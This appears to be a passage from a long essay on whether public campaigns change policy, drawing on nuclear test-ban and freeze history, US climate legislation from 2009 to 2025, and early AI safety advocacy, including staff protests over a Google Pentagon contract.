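Some staff left. A Google director resigned in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after the Pentagon deal became public. She resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Google replied that it reviews such contracts against its AI principles, gives staff safe ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report. Liguori said that colleagues were afraid to speak. Resigning let her speak more freely, but it ended her access to the people she wanted to persuade. Google can also absorb a few departures much more easily than it could have absorbed the loss of thousands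 of staff in 2018.

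## Did public campaigns change nuclear weapons policy?

Google could end its Maven contract without anyone else's agreement. Campaigners against nuclear weapons have usually wanted something harder to grant, because few governments will give up a weapon while a rival keeps it. They have also had to interest people who know little about warheads or nuclear strategy.

Two of their campaigns became very large anyway. The first opposed nuclear testing, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all tests except underground ones. The second, in the early 1980s, called for a "freeze" on nuclear weapons. There was never a freeze, but President Ronald Reagan, who fought the campaign, later signed the first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the campaigns deserve.

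### Fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and made all 23 of its crew ill. One died that September. Anyone could understand what had happened to the fishermen, including the many people who could not judge whether the country needed another bomb test. Fallout also contained strontium-90, which settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and ends up in children's bones and teeth because the body treats it like calcium.

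Experts disagreed about how dangerous fallout from nuclear tests was, partly because a tiny risk to each person can add up to many deaths. For example, if fallout gave everyone a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer, hardly anyone would have reason to worry about themselves, but about 30,000 people would die in a world of 3 billion. Defenders of testing tended to talk about the individual risk, and critics about the total deaths.

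In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling, who had already won a Nobel Prize, began a petition to end nuclear testing. The following January he gave the United Nations the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries. Signing was riskier than signing most petitions. In 1960 a US Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped Pauling collect signatures, and he refused.

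The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, started in 1957 and became known for its newspaper advertisements. As the sociologist David Meyer notes in *How to Save the World*, SANE and the Committee for Non-Violent Action agreed to specialise. SANE worked through conventional politics, and the other group took direct action.

In St. Louis, scientists and local volunteers began asking parents for their children's baby teeth in 1958, and eventually collected about 300,000. The first results, published in *Science* in 1961, showed strontium-90 increasing in children born in the early 1950s. It was hard for officials to dismiss evidence that material from bomb tests was in children's bodies, even though the survey didn't show that the children were ill.

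Protest most clearly affected what governments talked about. President Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own ideas, such as Atoms for Peace, a plan to share civilian nuclear technology. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf found that protest in the United States and abroad made the administration realise that arms talks would have to prioritise ending nuclear tests, as he summarises in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018).

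Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced a halt to nuclear tests in 1958, and Eisenhower joined five months later, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms*. But Pauling's petition could do little to stop the Soviet Union from resuming tests in September 1961 and exploding the largest bomb in history the next month.

### Why the governments signed in 1963

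The United States and Britain formally proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater in August 1962, seven weeks before the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Khrushchev rejected the proposal then but accepted much the same terms in July 1963, nine months after the crisis. Many people credit the treaty to the crisis, and it may explain why he changed his mind. But it can't explain why a test ban was already under negotiation, which Knopf's account of the protests explains better.

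Both governments also had their own reasons to sign. They had just finished large series of tests and could continue testing underground. A ban would make it harder for other countries to develop bombs, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China was getting worse that same month. In Luders's terms, the concession cost was low. The two governments did not agree to stop underground tests, which would have meant giving up more.

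Scientists had tried to make a complete test ban possible. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, let Soviet and Western scientists discuss arms control without committing their governments. At a September 1962 meeting, some of these scientists proposed sealed automatic stations that would detect underground explosions. That December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. Kennedy wanted more inspections, and the complete ban failed. Physics Today's review of Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* praises its detailed account of how Khrushchev's approach to the test ban developed.

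Norman Cousins, one of SANE's founders, met Khrushchev in December 1962 and April 1963 and carried messages between him and Kennedy. At Kennedy's request, he then helped organise a public campaign to get the test ban treaty through the Senate, which approved it by 80 votes to 19. This fits Knopf's broader finding that campaigners have little influence on the details once serious negotiations begin, but can matter again when a treaty needs ratifying.

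Kennedy needed Senate approval, so he promised a vigorous programme of underground testing to win over his military chiefs. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) offers a general reason for such bargains. A president with a dovish reputation lacks credibility when he proposes arms reductions, so he has to make concessions to win the support of better-informed politicians.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The treaty did not slow the arms race. Meyer points out that the number of tests rose after 1963, and argues that arms control helped protect the arms race from its opponents. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer 1984) describes a "collective sigh of relief" after the treaty, followed by apathy. The campaign had relied on the fear of fallout to interest people in nuclear weapons, and most of that fear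 went away when the tests moved underground, even though the weapons remained.

### The freeze

At the end of 1979, the defence researcher Randall Forsberg spoke to American peace groups that wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons. She suggested they ask both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying them. People could support this without deciding who had started the arms race or whether a particular missile was necessary, and opponents could not easily say that the United States would be disarming alone.

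Forsberg planned to spend several years building support before entering electoral politics. But activists in western Massachusetts put a nuclear weapons freeze on the ballot in November 1980, and 59 per cent of voters approved it in districts that also voted for Reagan (Cortright, 2022, *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*). Reagan had opposed earlier arms agreements, and members of his administration soon began talking about fighting and winning a nuclear war, which frightened people who had never thought much about missiles.

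On 12 June 1982, somewhere between 750,000 and a million people rallied in New York for the freeze. That autumn, voters approved it in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that the state and local votes together covered about a third of the American electorate, and that support averaged 72 per cent across five polls in 1983.

The freeze campaign had more difficulty in Congress. It had created an opportunity for legislation before it had its own ready, and Cortright describes how amendments made the House resolution muddled and contradictory. The House passed the resolution in May 1983, but it was not binding, and the Senate rejected a similar one. Later that month the House still voted to release money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that a freeze would have stopped.

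### How Reagan responded

The administration first tried to discredit the campaign. Robert McFarlane, who later became national security adviser, ran a group of officials from several departments who travelled the country to argue against it. Reagan said foreign agents had helped start it. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had found no evidence of Soviet control, as Wittner recounts.

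Officials also started to sound more like their critics. In April 1982, weeks after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles, which he presented as a way to save lives instead of avenging them. In his 1984 campaign he promised arms talks, and he won 49 states.

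Meyer's chapter in *How Social Movements Matter* (1999) treats this as co-optation. The freeze depended on Soviet agreement, so Reagan could say that he also wanted an agreement but that the Soviets couldn't be trusted to keep one. He used some of the freeze campaigners' language but gave them no say in what his negotiators proposed, whereas the AIDS activists had at least gained seats on committees.

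Protests in Europe had already produced a more consequential example. NATO planned to put new American missiles in Western Europe to counter Soviet SS-20s, and demonstrators there wanted neither side to have such missiles. In November 1981 Reagan proposed this "zero option". According to History News Network, State Department official Richard Burt told the activist Mary Kaldor on the evening of the proposal that the idea came from protesters' banners. Meyer says the administration made the offer only once its officials were convinced the Soviets would refuse.

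The Soviets did refuse, and the American missiles began to arrive in late 1983. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, eventually accepted the offer, and Reagan could hardly reject his own proposal. In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles. A concession that officials make only for show can therefore bind them later if someone accepts it.

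### Who deserves the credit?

Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, gives public campaigns the most credit. He argues that public pressure turned Reagan towards disarmament, and that the freeze campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s. David Gergen, Reagan's communications director, recalled that colleagues saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of the administration's defence programme. Robert McFarlane, a national security adviser to Reagan, told Wittner that the administration had feared the freeze could affect the 1984 election. George Shultz, the secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that Reagan suggested in late 1983 that if arms control remained a heated issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons.

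Wittner interviewed McFarlane in 1999, long after the events. Meyer warns that interviews and memoirs are poor evidence of a movement's influence, because officials prefer to credit themselves. But that bias makes officials more believable when they admit that protesters worried them. Historians now also have internal White House memos from the time, which Henry Maar uses in his book *Freeze!*. Cortright's review quotes officials' concern about an "accelerating growth of anti-nuclear sentiment". The memos are good evidence that the campaign frightened White House officials and changed what they said in public, but weaker evidence about why negotiators later agreed to scrap missiles.

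Much of this history comes from people who took part. In *Peace through strength*, Peterson (2011) complains that former members' memoirs dominate writing about the freeze, while historians of Reagan mostly play down the political threat it posed. Cortright ran SANE during the campaign, and Knopf was a student organiser. They may find it easier to notice the movement's successes, though this doesn't make them wrong. At a Wilson Center event, the retired American arms negotiator Stan Riveles broadly accepted Wittner's account but disagreed with him on important points.

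Knopf's claim is narrower than Wittner's and easier to defend. The administration wanted to finish a large build-up before negotiating, and he argues that the freeze campaign made it start talks earlier and prepare its proposals faster. Reagan proposed talks on long-range weapons in May 1982, when the campaign had been growing for two years, and they opened in Geneva on 29 June. The New York rally on 12 June came after his proposal, so it wasn't the cause. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf 1998) also found, using statistical analysis, that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek such talks during the Cold War. But there were few of these decisions, and frightening events could have caused both the protests and the talks.

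Other people credit Gorbachev. Soviet negotiators had walked out of arms talks in November 1983, and the large agreements came only after he took power, by which time the American campaign had faded. But he can't have caused the change in Reagan's rhetoric, since Reagan announced in January 1984, fourteen months before Gorbachev took office, that he wanted to resume negotiations.

Reagan's supporters think American military strength forced the Soviets to bargain. The INF Treaty is their best example, because it removed NATO missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory. If protesters had stopped NATO from deploying them, Gorbachev would have had less reason to scrap the SS-20s. American strength explains less well why Gorbachev took unilateral steps, such as a halt to nuclear tests that Reagan refused to join. In 1987 he also dropped his demand that Reagan restrict missile defence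 before they could agree on missiles in Europe.

Reagan may also have changed for private reasons. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". A diary entry is better evidence of what he felt than a memoir, but it can't show how much the film affected policy. Knopf thinks the freeze campaign may have brought out a dislike of nuclear weapons that Reagan already had.

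These explanations conflict less than their supporters suggest because they concern different decisions. The campaign probably explains much of the change in what Reagan said and some of the hurry to begin talks. The zero option came from European protest. Gorbachev's decisions explain most of the timing of the treaties, and the American missiles gave him an incentive to sign one of them.

### Scientists with a route to Moscow

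Gorbachev said in 1988 that his thinking had absorbed the conclusions of scientists, doctors and antiwar organisations. He had reason to flatter Western audiences, but there is other evidence that some of these groups reached him. Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that networks of scientists and physicians influenced Soviet arms policy from Khrushchev's time onwards, contrary to the common view that they had little effect.

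American and Soviet scientists began a new series of meetings in 1981. A 1989 article in Physics Today reports that these talks helped persuade the Soviet government to stop testing anti-satellite weapons in August 1983. That month the Soviet government also submitted a draft treaty to the United Nations that drew heavily on a model treaty by two American physicists, Richard Garwin and Kurt Gottfried. This is unusually good evidence that the physicists' ideas reached the Soviet government, because anyone can compare the two texts.

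The Americans were also lucky. One of their main contacts, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, became a close adviser to Gorbachev. The American physicist Frank von Hippel recalls in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (2021) that he and his colleagues had hoped the Soviet scientists were influential "but we didn't know".

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and extended the halt through 1986. That year he let a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Disagreement over inspections had helped prevent a complete test ban in 1963, but now American scientists were monitoring a Soviet test site without a treaty. Reagan still refused to stop American tests, and the Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987.

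It is hard to say how much the scientists changed policy. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, Velikhov says he took ideas about banning space weapons to the Soviet leadership and helped secure the 1983 moratorium, but he is describing his own success. Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, notes of a conversation that year, records that the Soviet archives contained less than Evangelista might have hoped. Gorbachev also already wanted to spend less on weapons, so he may have listened to the scientists because they gave him good arguments for doing so.

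### When two governments have to agree

A campaign can sometimes avoid the problem of a rival state by asking for something its own government can do alone. In New Zealand, activists in small boats had tried for years to block visits by American warships, and in 1984 a new Labour government banned ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power. The prime minister, David Lange, looked for a way to admit one American frigate, but his cabinet refused. The United States cut military and intelligence cooperation but did not impose trade sanctions. Meyer reports that public support for the ban rose from roughly 50 per cent in 1982 to 76 per cent in March 1985.

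| Ask | Who had to agree | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| End all nuclear tests, 1957–63 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | They stopped every kind except underground tests |
| Freeze nuclear arsenals, 1980–84 | The United States and the Soviet Union | No freeze, but earlier talks and a change in rhetoric |
| Stop the MX missile | The US president and Congress | 50 missiles instead of the planned 200 |
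| Keep nuclear ships out of New Zealand | New Zealand's government | A full ban |

New Zealand's campaigners got everything they asked for, but the resulting ban barely affected the superpowers' arsenals. The campaign against the MX missile shows that domestic pressure can sometimes do so. Peace Policy credits it with contributing to the reduction in MX missiles, though peace groups had help from ranchers and the Mormon Church, unusual allies who opposed plans to base the missiles in Utah and Nevada. Peace Policy also credits a separate campaign with getting Congress to cut off money for nuclear tests in 1992, but the Soviet Union no longer existed by then, which made it much easier for Congress to stop testing.

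Public pressure also tends to fall unevenly on rivals. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues that disarmament campaigns are much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. In 1982 a Soviet leader could reasonably wait to see whether protesters would stop NATO's missiles before offering anything in return. Asking both sides to freeze their arsenals was fair, but Soviet citizens had no vote or free press they could use to push for it. Western scientists could reach the Soviet leadership only because some of its advisers wanted to talk to them.

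A demand that two governments stop also requires a way for each to check on the other. Protesters can make the demand, but they can't settle how many inspections are enough. The Kennedy administration and Khrushchev failed to agree on that even when both said they wanted a complete test ban. The seismologists in Kazakhstan made some progress on the problem because they had instruments to offer as well as a cause, and because Gorbachev let them in. People calling for an international pause in AI development would face the same problem.

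## Why did US climate law fail in 2010 and pass in 2022?

The United States could limit its own greenhouse gas emissions without waiting for a rival to agree, yet Congress did not pass a major climate law until August 2022. Supporters of an earlier attempt, which failed in 2010, had relied mainly on negotiations among environmental groups, large companies and members of Congress. The 2022 law followed several years of protest and election campaigning by young activists. The comparison seems to show that outside pressure works, although the 2022 law was also a different kind of law and needed fewer votes, and Congress repealed much of it within three years.

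### The bargain that fell short

The 2009 bill would have set up a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Suppose two power companies each emit 60 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the government gives each of them permits for 50. The first can cut emissions for $10 a tonne and the second for $50. If each cut 10 tonnes, they would spend $600 in total. If the first cuts 20 tonnes and sells its 10 spare permits to the second for $30 each, the same total cut costs $200, and both companies are better off. In 1990, Republicans had accepted a similar system for the pollution that causes acid rain.

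The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of large companies and environmental groups, launched in 2007 to negotiate a plan. Its leaders expected many Democrats from coal and oil states to vote no, so they needed some Republican votes, which they hoped business support would win. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill by 219 votes to 212, with 8 Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. In the Senate, opponents can block most bills that lack the support of 60 of the 100 senators. One compromise after another fell apart, and in July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up without holding a vote.

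In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the failure on elites bargaining without organised support across the country while opposition grew on the right. She thought the bargaining favoured companies, which could help write the bill in USCAP while belonging to trade associations that lobbied against it. The environmental groups had no alternative if the talks collapsed, so they kept making concessions, such as free permits for polluters.

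Supporters of the bill spent heavily on reaching the public. One campaign, Clean Energy Works, reportedly had about 200 organisers in 28 states and spent about $50 million on advertising. But its slogan, "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security", gave families little idea of what the bill would do for them. Opponents said the bill would cost each family up to $3,100 a year. In a May 2009 poll, only 24 per cent of people said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

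Skocpol compared this with the campaign for Obama's health care law, which passed in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, required each member of its steering committee to contribute two staff and at least half a million dollars in resources. Its local groups pressed House Democrats in dozens of districts. In January 2010 a Republican, Scott Brown, unexpectedly won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, which endangered both bills. The health coalition kept pushing Democrats to pass the health bill, but the climate campaign had no equivalent coalition.

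The people in Washington whom Skocpol interviewed about the health law, especially those in the Senate, dismissed the coalition's efforts. She thinks they overlooked pressure that came through the House. She may be right, but her main example of outside pressure then depends on trusting her judgement over that of people who were there.

### The recession, the president and the filibuster

Some environmentalists told Skocpol that no climate bill could have passed during a deep recession. She replied that the House had passed one, and that Congress had passed a huge health law in the same economy. PBS (2010) noted that the economy was worse when the House voted. The recession still gave opponents a strong argument about jobs and energy costs, so it may have made a close vote harder to win without making it impossible.

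Others blamed Obama. Eric Pooley argued in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that the bill failed because the president chose to push health care instead. Pooley was a journalist who wrote a book about the bill and then joined the Environmental Defense Fund, a leading member of USCAP. Skocpol pointed out that the White House had helped win the last votes in the House, and doubted that any speech by Obama would have moved Republican senators. Pooley also denied that campaigners had relied on USCAP alone, saying they planned both inside and outside campaigns but had too little time to build a grassroots movement before the opportunity passed. He agreed with Skocpol that they had no answer to the Tea Party.

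The climate writer Joe Romm raised a stronger objection in Grist. Congress can pass some budget measures through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Democrats kept this option open for health care but not for climate. According to Pooley's book, Reid told two USCAP leaders, Jim Rogers of Duke Energy and Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund, in March 2009 that he might use it for the climate bill. Romm says they persuaded him not to. Rogers regarded the 60-vote rule as insurance that the bill would suit his company. The White House and the chairman of the Senate budget committee also opposed using reconciliation.

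Judging roughly by the House vote, a simple majority in the Senate might have been within reach. Of the 255 House Democrats who voted, 44 opposed the bill, or about 17 per cent. At the end of 2009 the Democratic caucus had 60 senators. If the same share of them had opposed the bill, about 50 would have been left, just enough with the vice president's tie-breaking vote. The real number might have been lower, because coal and oil states have more weight in the Senate than in the House, but a simple majority was still a far better prospect than 60 votes.

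The filibuster also weakens Skocpol's comparison. Health reformers could win with Democratic votes alone, so they needed pressure on Democrats in their home districts. The climate campaigners needed Republican votes, and a similar coalition might not have won any over. Her argument better explains why Democrats put health care first, since they knew that organised groups in their districts would notice if they dropped it.

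### The Green New Deal

The Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate activists founded in 2017, set out to change Democrats' priorities. On 13 November 2018, a week after Democrats won the House, about 200 people protested in the office of their leader, Nancy Pelosi, and demanded a plan. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected member of Congress, joined them, and the press coverage made her and Sunrise nationally famous. Activists returned the next month to hold more sit-ins and lobby at over 50 congressional offices, according to the group's statement in Common Dreams (2018).

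Pelosi was an odd person for Sunrise to treat as an enemy, since she had already got one climate bill through the House, but she could respond to the pressure, and Sunrise could threaten her party's members in primary elections, in line with political mediation theory. Sunrise endorsed 20 candidates for Congress in 2018, and half of them won. In 2020 it helped Senator Ed Markey, co-author of the 2009 bill, beat a younger primary challenger who had been well ahead in the polls.

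Markey and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Green New Deal as a resolution in February 2019. It called for rapid emissions cuts, public investment, millions of well-paid jobs and a fairer economy. It stated aims but gave few policy details, and Democratic leaders dismissed it as unrealistic. But Meunier reports in *How youth-led climate movements played a role* that 16 of the 26 candidates for the Democratic presidential nomination endorsed it, and that nearly all of them pledged to refuse money from fossil fuel interests. Sunrise claims that 23 of 25 candidates endorsed it. Joe Biden published a less ambitious plan and eventually signed the pledge on donations.

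Biden then formed a joint task force with his defeated rival Bernie Sanders, and Ocasio-Cortez co-chaired its work on climate. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Climate, jobs, and growth*, Biden's final platform drew on the task force's recommendations and promised $2 trillion to clean up the energy sector by 2035.

### From demands to tax credits

Meanwhile, policy experts had been turning the movement's demands into legislation. Jay Inslee, the governor of Washington, ran for president in 2020 on climate change alone and published more than 200 pages of proposals. His campaign failed, but some of the people involved founded Evergreen Action, an advocacy group that promoted the proposals in Congress. In *Event Debrief*, the political scientist Leah Stokes contrasts the "insider strategy" of 2009 with the combination of lobbying and public campaigning that she and others used this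 time. She worked with Evergreen Action, so she is partly assessing her own success.

The BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, focused on jobs. Its members disagreed on many issues, and promised to warn each other before taking a public position that the other side opposed. They wanted Congress to tie clean energy subsidies to working conditions, and it did. Under the final law, a large solar farm could claim a tax credit worth 6 per cent of its cost, or 30 per cent if it met rules on wages and apprenticeships. It could claim another 10 percentage points for building in an area where a coal mine had closed.

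This approach also avoided the main political weakness of the 2009 bill. A cap on emissions raises the price of dirty energy, and opponents can estimate the cost to a household, whereas a tax credit makes clean energy cheaper and spreads the cost across all taxpayers. Tax credits also suited reconciliation, which is limited to taxes, spending and other budget matters.

### The bargain with Joe Manchin

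Democrats used reconciliation this time, but they had only 50 senators and could not lose one. The House passed a large bill on climate and social programmes in autumn 2021. Just before Christmas, Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state, said he wouldn't support it as written. NRDC's *With the Inflation Reduction Act, Congress Takes a Monumental Step* describes talks continuing into the new year. In July 2022 Manchin seemed to end the talks, then reached a private agreement with the Senate leader, Chuck Schumer. The Senate passed the renamed Inflation Reduction Act on 7 August by 51 votes to 50, with no Republicans in favour.

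Stokes says that Russia's invasion of Ukraine put pressure on Manchin by raising energy prices, and that public criticism, including her own article in the *New York Times*, helped bring him back. The claim about energy prices is more plausible than the one about criticism. Donald Trump won West Virginia by almost 39 percentage points in 2020, so criticism from climate activists was unlikely to threaten Manchin's seat and might even have helped him there.

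The commentator Matthew Yglesias offers a different explanation in Slow Boring's *How the Green New Deal became the Inflation Reduction Act*. He thinks Manchin eventually backed the bill because it supported hydrogen, nuclear power and carbon capture, which Manchin believed could benefit his state. The bill also made it easier for companies to lease land for oil and gas. Yglesias argues that relatively little of the law's content came from the Green New Deal, and that the law was the work of elites acting on an issue that only about 2 per cent of voters called the country's most important problem.

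| Part of the outcome | Where it mainly came from |
|---|---|
| A high place for climate on the Democrats' agenda | Sunrise and the Green New Deal campaign |
| Subsidies instead of a price on carbon | The Green New Deal campaign, and moderate groups that had favoured public investment for longer |
| Larger credits for good wages, apprenticeships and former coal areas | The BlueGreen Alliance |
| Support for hydrogen, nuclear power and carbon capture | Unions, Biden and the negotiations with Manchin |
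| Easier leasing for oil and gas | The negotiations with Manchin |

Sunrise objected to the last of these. In a statement published by Common Dreams (2022), it called the law a historic investment that also contained "massive handouts to fossil fuel millionaires and Joe Manchin". The law also left out most of the wider social programme that activists had attached to climate policy.

Even Yglesias accepts that the left got climate onto the agenda. He recalls asking a senior Democrat, who had encouraged donors to fund Sunrise, why anyone would tie emissions to so many unrelated causes. The Democrat said he had feared after 2016 that his party would win power and spend its first year on health care again. He thought that telling young left-wing activists these causes were all one struggle could move climate to the front of the agenda. Yglesias found this far-fetched at the time but admits that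 it is almost exactly what happened. The Nation's *We Can Thank Green New Dealers for the Inflation Reduction Act* similarly argues that the movement made clean energy investment something Democrats had to pass.

Meunier goes further and argues that the law would probably not have passed without young activists. She relies mainly on press reports and activists' own accounts, and has no comparison that could show what Democrats would have done without the activists. Other changes may also have helped the law pass. A 2018 report by the United Nations' climate panel had alarmed many people, clean energy had become much cheaper since 2009, and most of the Democrats who would have voted against a climate bill in 2009 had lost their seats or retired. The strongest case for the movement's influence is that it changed Democrats' priorities. In 2009 they kept reconciliation for health care, and in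 2021 they used it for a bill with climate at its centre. Between those years, protest had raised the importance of climate within the party, which fits the evidence that protest has most influence at the agenda stage.

### What Congress took back

On 4 July 2025 President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which had also passed the Senate 51 to 50 through reconciliation. It ended the credits for electric cars, phased out those for wind and solar power, and cancelled most of the 2022 law's unspent grants and loans. New wind and solar projects generally had to be under construction by 4 July 2026 to keep their subsidies. The Department of Energy celebrated this deadline in *Secretary Wright Applauds End of New Federal Wind and Solar Subsidies* (2026).

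Supporters had hoped that factories and solar farms would give Republicans a reason to defend the law. About two dozen Republicans in Congress said they wanted to keep clean energy incentives, but almost all of them voted for the repeal (Bittle, 2026, *Biden's climate law is dead. The energy transition might not be*). Local investment gave them a reason to object in public, but voting against Trump's main tax bill would have meant opposing their party on much more than energy.

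People disagree about how much of the Inflation Reduction Act survived. The Center for American Progress' *Lessons From Implementing the Inflation Reduction Act* (2026) says that Republicans repealed most of its historic provisions, but *Glass Half Full* (Bermel 2026) finds that a majority of the tax credits remain, though often with new restrictions. Nuclear power, geothermal energy, battery storage and carbon capture all kept credits. Manchin and the unions had favoured several of these technologies and many environmentalists had not, so the parts of the law that came from compromise seem to have lasted better than the parts activists valued most. This may be because Republicans already liked those technologies.

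Bermel also used a power-sector model to compare current policy with the 2022 law and Biden's regulations. Between 2025 and 2035, current policy preserves 74 per cent of the new clean capacity and 67 per cent of the emissions cuts. These figures include changes that would have happened without the law or regulations, so the surviving share of those policies' effect is smaller. For example, if companies would have built 100 new wind and solar farms under the old policies and 60 without them, then building 74 now preserves only 14 of the 40 extra farms, or about a third. The model also leaves out some of the Trump administration's other actions, such as freezing permits, which Bermel expects to reduce construction in the near term.

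Money that agencies had already awarded was harder to take back than future tax breaks. *How $600B of Biden's clean energy funding escaped Trump's cuts* (Blaeser, Storrow and Tamborrino, 2026) covers nearly $1.6 trillion for climate, energy and infrastructure from all of Biden's programmes. Republicans had eliminated more than $540 billion in tax incentives, but about $600 billion in spending had so far escaped. This gives campaigners a reason to care how quickly a government carries out a law.

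Pooley wrote in 2013 that no landmark environmental law had ever passed without support from both parties. The 2022 law passed with the votes of 50 senators from one party, but a law passed this way is vulnerable to repeal once the other party holds 50 seats.

### How climate became a partisan issue

Democrats and Republicans in Congress once differed only moderately on the environment. Skocpol measured the gap using scores from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that rates each member from 0 to 100. The difference between the parties' averages grew from 24 points in 1970 to 29 in 1990, then to 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. The League began to include more votes on climate change, which may explain some of this growth, but the growth is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

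Most of the split happened before Sunrise existed, which counts against blaming young activists for it. Politicians also don't seem to have been following their voters. Between the mid-1990s and 2006, Republican and Democratic voters differed by only about 10 to 15 points on whether the government spent too little on the environment. Republican politicians moved before their voters did, and much further.

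Skocpol attributes this to companies that depended on fossil fuels, conservative donors, and think tanks that cast doubt on climate science. She cites a study by Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman of 141 books published between 1972 and 2005 that disputed environmental problems. Conservative think tanks published 130 of them or had ties to their authors, and the number of such books rose sharply in the 1990s, as Republican voting records changed. As Skocpol acknowledges, this doesn't prove that the books changed anyone's vote. Republicans were also becoming more hostile to taxes and regulation in general, which would have turned them against climate policy even if no one had campaigned against the science.

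Concern about warming rose among Republicans as well as Democrats until about the middle of 2007, even after Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, released his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006. This timing weakens the common theory that Gore made climate change partisan. Frederick Mayer, whose study of television coverage Skocpol uses, found that Fox News began to present climate science as a hoax and Gore as a hypocrite in February 2007, the month his film won its Oscars. Gore's fame may have made him a convenient target. Fox ran 190 stories on climate that year, up from 39 in 2006, and Republican voters then became much more sceptical.

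Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins built a quarterly index of public concern about climate change, starting in 2002. They found that what politicians said and how they voted affected concern more than extreme weather or news about science did. Concern fell when Republicans in Congress opposed environmental bills and rose when Democrats talked about the threat. The index covers the whole public, so it can't show whether Democrats' speeches also lowered concern among Republican voters.

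Activists may have deepened the division later. Fox covered the Green New Deal so heavily that by March 2019 Republicans were more familiar with it than Democrats were. Trump called the 2022 law the "Green New Scam", although it contained little of the original plan. A slogan that unites one party can give the other something to campaign against, and its reputation may carry over to a later compromise. But Congress was already so divided by then that a quieter movement would probably not have won many Republican votes.

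Quiet bargaining did not prevent counter-mobilisation in 2009. USCAP had business members, a market-based plan and a nonpartisan message, but Skocpol concludes that its campaign "did much to provoke and mobilize fierce enemies". Pooley says that the big oil companies stayed out of the fight in the House and joined in earnest only that summer, after the House had passed the bill. Tea Party activists filled Democrats' local meetings at the same time. In the next year's primaries, they helped defeat Republicans such as Mike Castle of Delaware, who had voted for the bill. Republican senators who might have supported a compromise could see that they risked the same defeat, and the climate campaign had few organised voters in their states who could back them.

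## What have inside and outside pressure on AI achieved so far?

Much like the climate campaigners of 2009, AI risk advocates started by working almost entirely with people in power. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes a Social Change Lab report that called most AI advocacy "insider-focused". By the end of 2026, activists were marching in London and San Francisco, American voters had turned against data centres, and the heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown. Many of these events happened within weeks of each other, so it helps to ask which came first.

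### Early gains on the inside

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, it required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of its safety tests. Protest can't explain this order. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that only two people took part that year in the first British protest by PauseAI, a group that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI. They met outside Google DeepMind's London office. ChatGPT had made AI famous the previous winter, and in May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives used an outside tactic that didn't need a crowd when they signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

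Biden issued the order without Congress, so his successor could cancel it the same way. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

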